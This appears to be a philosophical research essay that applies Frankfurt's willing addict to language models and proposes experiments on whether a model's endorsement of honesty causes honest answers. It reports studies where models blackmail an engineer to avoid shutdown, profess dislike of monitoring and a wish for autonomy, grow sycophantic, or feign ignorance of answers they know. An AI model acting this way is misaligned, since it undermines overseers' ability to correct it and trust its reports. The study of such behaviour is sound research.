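Addicts' control is probably impaired, but most of their cravings are not literally irresistible. This doesn't undermine Frankfurt's example, since he was free to imagine an unusual addict, but a real willing addict is often in a different position. Suppose a woman who likes being a smoker lights a cigarette, and that she would have resisted the urge if she had disliked being one. Her approval may add nothing to the urge, but it explains why she doesn't resist, as with the contented driver coasting downhill.

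This smoker's urge leads her to smoke partly because she is happy for it to do so, provided that a lack of resistance can count as a cause. Frankfurt's puzzle arises in real life only when a craving would have defeated the person's best efforts to resist it. A willing addict is unlikely to find out whether hers would, because she never tries to resist.

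## How to test whether an AI system's endorsement does causal work

Suppose a large language model tells its developers that it values honesty and is glad they trained it to be honest. They rewarded it for honest answers, which gave it a disposition to answer honestly. It would probably do so even if it had never said anything in favour of honesty. Its disposition therefore resembles the willing addict's craving, and its approval resembles his delight.

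Philosophers dispute whether states like these are desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that most theories of desire would allow language models equipped with memory and plans to have desires, though a theory that ties desire to conscious pleasure might not. We can ask the causal question without settling this dispute, because it concerns only whether one state of the system helps to produce its behavior.

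The parallel with Frankfurt's willing addict is closest if the model approves of its own disposition. The addict wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him, and the equivalent for a model would be wanting its trained honesty to guide its answers. A model that says it values honesty has expressed only something like a first-order attitude. The experiments described below change attitudes simpler than endorsement in Frankfurt's sense, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

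A researcher can copy a language model exactly, change each copy in one respect and give all the copies the same tasks. This is a major advantage over experiments on addicts, since nobody can repeat the same evening with the same man and change only his attitude.

### Asking the model

Asking the model whether its endorsement moves it would be easier, but its answer may not be reliable. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested how far a model's reports about itself depend on its internal state. A language model works in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey found the pattern of activations that goes with a word such as "bread", added it while the model was working, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the added concept at most about 20%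 of the time. It reported no such thoughts in 100 trials where nothing had been added. Its reports therefore sometimes depended on its internal state, but it usually missed the added concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to identification. The model reads a sentence and is asked for the first word that comes to mind, but the experimenter fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When asked whether it meant to say "bread", the model normally replies that it was an accident. But if the experimenter adds the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it reads the sentence, the model more often claims it meant to say the word, and may invent a reason. Adding the pattern after the word has appeared does not have this effect.

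A model that claims as its own a word the experimenter wrote is making a mistake that a man might make if he was about to raise his arm and somebody else lifted it. His report would reflect a real intention, but the intention did not raise his arm. Similarly, a model might report that it told the truth because it values honesty, and the report might reflect a real internal state that had no influence on the answer.

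### Taking the endorsement away

A more direct approach is to remove the endorsement and see whether the model still answers honestly. If it does, the endorsement may still have had a causal role because, as with the willing addict, something else may be enough to produce the behavior. The endorsement could have been contributing to the honesty, serving as a backup in case the other cause failed, or doing nothing, and the test would give the same result in all three cases.

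To find out whether a model's endorsement of honesty could keep it honest, we have to weaken its trained disposition toward honesty and see whether it stays honest.

A large change would be easier to interpret. If removing the endorsement cut the rate of honest answers from 98% to 60%, the endorsement would pass the but-for test, provided the removal had not damaged anything else. The result is hard to interpret only if the rate stays the same, as we should expect if the model resembles the willing addict.

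### Four conditions

The experiment needs four copies of the model. Two have the full trained disposition to be honest, and two have a weaker one, perhaps because the researchers saved them before the honesty training had finished. In each pair, only one copy endorses honesty. The researchers give every copy the same tasks, where lying would be convenient, and count how often each copy tells the truth. The figures in this table are invented.

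| Trained disposition | Endorsement | Honest answers if the endorsement is inert | Honest answers if it is overdetermining or on standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Present | 98% | 98% |
| Intact | Removed | 98% | 97% |
| Weakened | Present | 30% | 80% |
| Weakened | Removed | 30% | 30% |

An inert endorsement has no effect whether the disposition is intact (98 − 98 = 0 points) or weakened (30 − 30 = 0 points). In the last column, the endorsement adds 1 point when the disposition is intact (98 − 97) and 50 points when it is weakened (80 − 30). A researcher who compared only the first two copies, whose disposition is intact, would find an effect of 0 or 1 point and could hardly tell the two columns apart.

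Chance could easily produce a one-point difference. The researcher would need about 3,800 tasks per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 98% and 97% at the usual standard of significance. A 50-point difference would be obvious with 200 tasks per copy. Most of the information therefore comes from the copies with the weakened disposition.

Weakening the disposition lowers the model's honesty by 18 points if it endorses honesty and by 67 if it does not, so the endorsement prevents 49 points of the drop. But these are averages, and overdetermination is a claim about particular acts. The third copy lied in a fifth of tasks, so the endorsement was not enough there. The fourth copy told the truth in 30% of tasks without any endorsement. Only about half of the tasks therefore provide evidence that the endorsement can keep the model honest.

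### Is the endorsement already working?

The last column covers both overdetermination and standby, and we can't distinguish them by outcomes alone. With the boat, we could feel whether the second rope was taut before anyone touched the first. In a language model, we would have to measure whether some intermediate step is already active while the disposition is intact. That step could be a pattern of activations that carries the endorsement's influence to the choice of answer.

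Finding an active pattern doesn't show that it affects the answer. Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The instruction strengthened Claude Opus 4.1's representation of the unrelated concept as the model wrote, but the representation faded to its normal level by the last layer, so it had effectively no influence on the text. A model's representation of honesty as something it cares about might fade the same way.

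In a better test, the researchers would record the pattern in the first copy, which has both the endorsement and the full disposition, and then hold it at that value while weakening the disposition. If the endorsement had already been contributing, the recorded pattern would keep supporting honest answers, and the rate would be about 80%. If the endorsement had been on standby, the recorded pattern would be inactive. Keeping it inactive would prevent the endorsement from compensating for the weakened disposition, and the rate would fall to about 30%.

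This applies the 2005 Halpern–Pearl test to a model. Researchers already know how to copy activations from one run of a model into another. Finding a pattern that carries all of the endorsement's influence would be harder. If they missed some of that influence, a standby endorsement could start to act through another route and keep the rate at 80%. It would then look as though the endorsement had been contributing all along.

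They could check for this by recording the pattern in the second copy, which has no endorsement, and holding the pattern at that value in the third copy. The rate should then be about 30% whether the endorsement is overdetermining or on standby. A higher rate would mean that the endorsement was influencing the rate in some other way.

### How the test can mislead

The test assumes that researchers can change the endorsement and the disposition separately, which may be difficult. Lindsey describes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky choices. When asked about their attitude to risk, these models described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different considerations, and the models could then report those weights accurately. In both studies, changing a model's behavior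 also changed its self-description.

If weakening a model's honesty also removed its endorsement of honesty, the third copy would score 30% rather than 80%, and the test would miss an endorsement that does affect behavior. If the training that removed the endorsement also weakened the disposition to be honest, the second copy's score would drop, and the endorsement would appear to be a cause even if it had no effect.

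Training can also change attitudes that nobody meant to change. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples that expressed particular values, which made the models express other values too, including some that contrasted with the intended one. Whichever value the researchers chose, the models also became more validating and sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). A sycophantic model might lie more often to please users, regardless of its attitude toward honesty.

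Researchers can guard against some of this by asking the weakened copies whether they still endorse honesty. They can also give another copy the same amount of training to remove an unrelated attitude, such as a liking for sonnets. If that copy also becomes less honest, the training itself causes some of the loss of honesty.

A score near 100% can hide the endorsement's contribution because it has little room to rise. Researchers can use harder tasks, or they can measure the probability the model assigns to an honest answer as well as whether it gives one. An endorsement might raise that probability on every task while changing few answers, much as an endorsement of 5 units strengthened a craving that was already strong enough.

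Weakening the disposition too much can also hide the endorsement's contribution. If the endorsement works by amplifying the model's disposition to be honest, as an addict's endorsement might double a craving, it would have nothing to amplify once that disposition was gone. Researchers should therefore weaken the disposition in several steps.

The most serious problem may be that removing the words does not necessarily remove the attitude. A man who has promised his family never to mention opium again may love it as much as ever. A model trained not to say that it values honesty might still value it in whatever way it did before. The third and fourth copies would then both score 80%, and a powerful endorsement would seem to have no effect.

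Adding words to a prompt can also mislead. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) used prompts to give a model one dominant human value, then studied its everyday behaviour, its helpfulness to others and its attitude to charity. The model's values and behaviour were related in much the way that people's are. This is some evidence that a professed value can affect conduct while the model's other dispositions stay the same. But telling a model that it values kindness is very close to telling it to be kind, and an actor given that direction may perform kindly without endorsing kindness.

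### A belief that stops a model from answering

Training a model on what it says about itself gives better evidence than a prompt, because the model receives no instruction when the researchers test it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, took six beliefs from a theory that underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Three were that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the others were their opposites. For each belief, the researchers wrote a few hundred short reactions that someone who held it might have to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained separate versions of ten language models on each set.

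The training affected behavior unrelated to late buses. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable were about three to six times as likely as models trained on the opposite belief to reply "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly. The researchers had predicted this before testing it, and it held in all five sets of models.

These results correspond roughly to the two conditions with the disposition intact, except that the researchers replaced one self-belief with its opposite instead of removing it. The models still had the knowledge they needed, but what they had learned to say about themselves affected whether they used it. So self-descriptions can be connected to conduct they don't describe. However, the training may have taught the models a generally hesitant manner that produced both the gloomy reactions and the refusals to answer.

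Wu and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for a related result. They gave the models a questionnaire about 96 everyday situations, with each possible reply expressing one of the six beliefs. After training, the models chose replies that expressed the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, even in parts of the questionnaire on topics the training hadn't covered. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect, and the shift was too specific to be just a more negative or positive tone.

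The shift also depended on whose reactions the sentences were presented as. In one model, the same sentences produced a shift of 22.0 points when training presented them as the model's own replies, 16.5 when it presented them as another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. This is suggestive, but it concerns answers to a questionnaire, and a person can hold a belief without being glad of it. A model that describes itself as incapable is more like Velleman's colleague, who stopped smoking by ceasing to think of himself as a smoker, than like the willing addict.

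Two other findings would help someone running the four-copy experiment. The trained belief remained when the researchers gave the model a different role to play, so changing a model's stated identity may not change its attitudes. They also reproduced part of the shift in an untrained model by adding a single pattern to its activations, which would be a good place to start looking for the intermediate step.

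### Teaching reasons as well as conduct

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied professed values and conduct in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

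They also trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI does not have to resist any temptation in these conversations, yet misconduct in the tests fell to about 1%. The quality of the advice mattered, since the rate was 19% when they left out a final step in which a model rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's stated principles.

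The results of Kutasov and colleagues fit roughly into the four conditions, though the researchers did not set out to test endorsement. This table gives the share of tests in which the model behaved well.

| Did the model train on examples of resisting temptation? | With ethical reasoning or advice | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | About 97% | 85% |
| No | About 99% | 78% |

The ethical reasoning makes a difference of about 12 points when the model also trained on good conduct, and about 21 when it did not. As in the last column of the invented figures, the difference is larger when there is less training in the conduct itself. The comparison is loose because the advice came from a different and much smaller set of examples. Claude Sonnet 4 had also been through safety training beforehand, so its disposition was never very weak.

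A deeper problem is that giving a model reasons during training is different from the model having an endorsement when it acts. Someone who learns a formula through its proof may use it more reliably than someone who memorised it, and may still use it reliably after forgetting the proof. The reasons may likewise have given the model a better disposition that no longer depends on them. To find out, the researchers would have to take the model that misbehaves in 3% of tests, remove its attachment to the values it cites, and test it again.

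It is also unclear which attitude researchers should remove. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the character that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one set of tests. But the models gave different answers when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thinks. A model might therefore describe Claude's values accurately without adopting them.

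One of their comparisons would better isolate the effect of professed values. They prepared two versions of a smaller model, both trained on the documents about Claude. They then trained one on ordinary conversations and the other only on answering questions about its own values and beliefs. Any difference in how the two versions behaved would come from training the model in what to say about itself, but it would not show whether the endorsement was active when the model acted.

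### New preferences, same behaviour

A model's professed preferences can also change without any obvious change in what it does. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment by Chua and colleagues, who trained models on text that claimed consciousness. The models then said they disliked having their reasoning monitored, were sad about being shut down and wanted more autonomy, none of which the text had mentioned. But they remained "cooperative and helpful" on practical tasks.

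The experiment leaves open whether these preferences can affect conduct, because it compares models whose cooperative disposition is intact, and that disposition may have been enough to keep them helpful whatever they wanted. A dislike of monitoring might affect conduct only where that disposition is weaker. Here the professed attitude opposes the trained disposition instead of supporting it, so the model is more like an unwilling addict than a willing one. The fourfold design would still apply, and a developer would have good reason to run the other half of it.

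General cooperativeness may also be too crude a measure. *When AI Says It Feels* reports on models trained on text about autonomy, inner perception and self-preservation. The researchers measured several parts of cooperation separately, including whether a model commits to an answer, stays accurate when the user disagrees, and changes its mind under pressure. These parts did not always change together. A model could therefore seem as cooperative as before, on average, while becoming more stubborn and less evasive.

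### What Anthropic hopes an endorsement will do

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its models to have, and Anthropic uses it to train them. Anthropic hopes that Claude will endorse these values on reflection, partly because it expects endorsement to affect behavior. It argues that imposed values are likely to be "brittle", whereas values that someone has examined and endorsed are more robust. If this is right, a model that endorses its values should behave better under pressure than one that does not.

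But Anthropic also does not want Claude's safety to depend on whether Claude accepts the reasons for it. Safety here includes not undermining human efforts to oversee and correct AI systems. If Claude stopped agreeing with the reasons, it should still behave safely, as in the small drop from 98% to 97%. Together, the two hopes match the last column of the invented figures. Anthropic wants an endorsement that could sustain the behavior on its own, and something else that would sustain it without the endorsement.

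A Claude model's statement that it endorses the constitution is weak evidence that either hope has come true, because training on the document encourages that statement. Suppose a model would endorse its values 99% of the time if they would hold up under pressure and 97% of the time if they would not, and would otherwise reject them. Someone who was 50% confident that the values would hold up should become only about 50.5% confident after an endorsement, but should drop to 25% after a rejection. These figures are invented, but they show why disagreement can be more informative than agreement when training favours agreement.

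Anthropic asks to hear about any disagreement and gets comments on the constitution from its current models. It also acknowledges that Claude may be unsure whether its reports about itself match what happens inside it. It wants Claude to try to predict its own behaviour accurately, as one of several safe behaviours. These predictions would be worth collecting before the four-copy experiment. If a model correctly predicted how it would behave with a weakened disposition, its account of its own motives would deserve more trust.

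### Which result would satisfy each account?

The philosophical accounts disagree about what such an experiment would have to find. The table shows what each account implies for the honest model, assuming for the sake of argument that the model's attitudes are of the right kind.

| Account | Result that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt in 1971 | The endorsement contributes while the disposition is intact, so the rate stays near 80% when researchers hold the intermediate pattern fixed |
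| Frankfurt in 1978, extended from movements to dispositions | The rate is 80% with the endorsement and 30% without it once the disposition weakens, even if the endorsement was only on standby |
| Frankfurt in 2004, and any mesh theory that requires only fit | Any of the patterns, as long as the model really endorses its disposition |
| Stump on freedom of the will | The endorsement produces the conduct, and reversing it changes the conduct while the disposition is intact |
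| Velleman | The model's motive to do what makes sense to it adds force to its honesty |
| Bratman | The endorsement shapes how the model reasons and plans over many tasks, and leads to honest answers through that reasoning |
| Sripada | The same as for Frankfurt in 1971, if the endorsement is part of something the model cares about |
| Gorman | Whatever produces the honest answers also makes the model likely to approve of them on reflection |
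| Fischer and Ravizza | The process that produces the answers belongs to the model and responds to good reasons for acting differently |

The four conditions do not test the last of these. To test it, researchers would have to vary the model's reasons instead of its endorsement, for example by giving it a case where a lie would save someone's life. The experiment by Betley and colleagues comes closest to what Gorman requires, because the same training produced both the models' conduct and their accurate description of it. But a model can describe itself as risk-seeking without approving of being so.

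Stump's condition conflicts with Anthropic's aim that Claude stay safe whatever it thinks. If reversing Claude's endorsement of human oversight made it resist oversight, its will might be free in her sense, but its safety would depend on its agreement. A model that stayed safe either way would fail her condition, as the willing addict does. On Frankfurt's 1971 account, a model could act freely and still be safe whether or not it agreed, because its endorsement can help produce safe conduct that would have happened anyway.

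On Frankfurt's 2004 view, the causal results would not matter, but researchers would still need evidence that the model endorses anything. An endorsement that adds nothing to the model's honest answers might still affect its other behavior. For example, the model might object when a user asks for help with a misleading advertisement, or choose honest examples when its developers ask it to help train another model. If removing the endorsement didn't change this behavior either, and researchers found no other sign of it inside the model, they would have little reason to think the model had ever done more than say it endorsed something.
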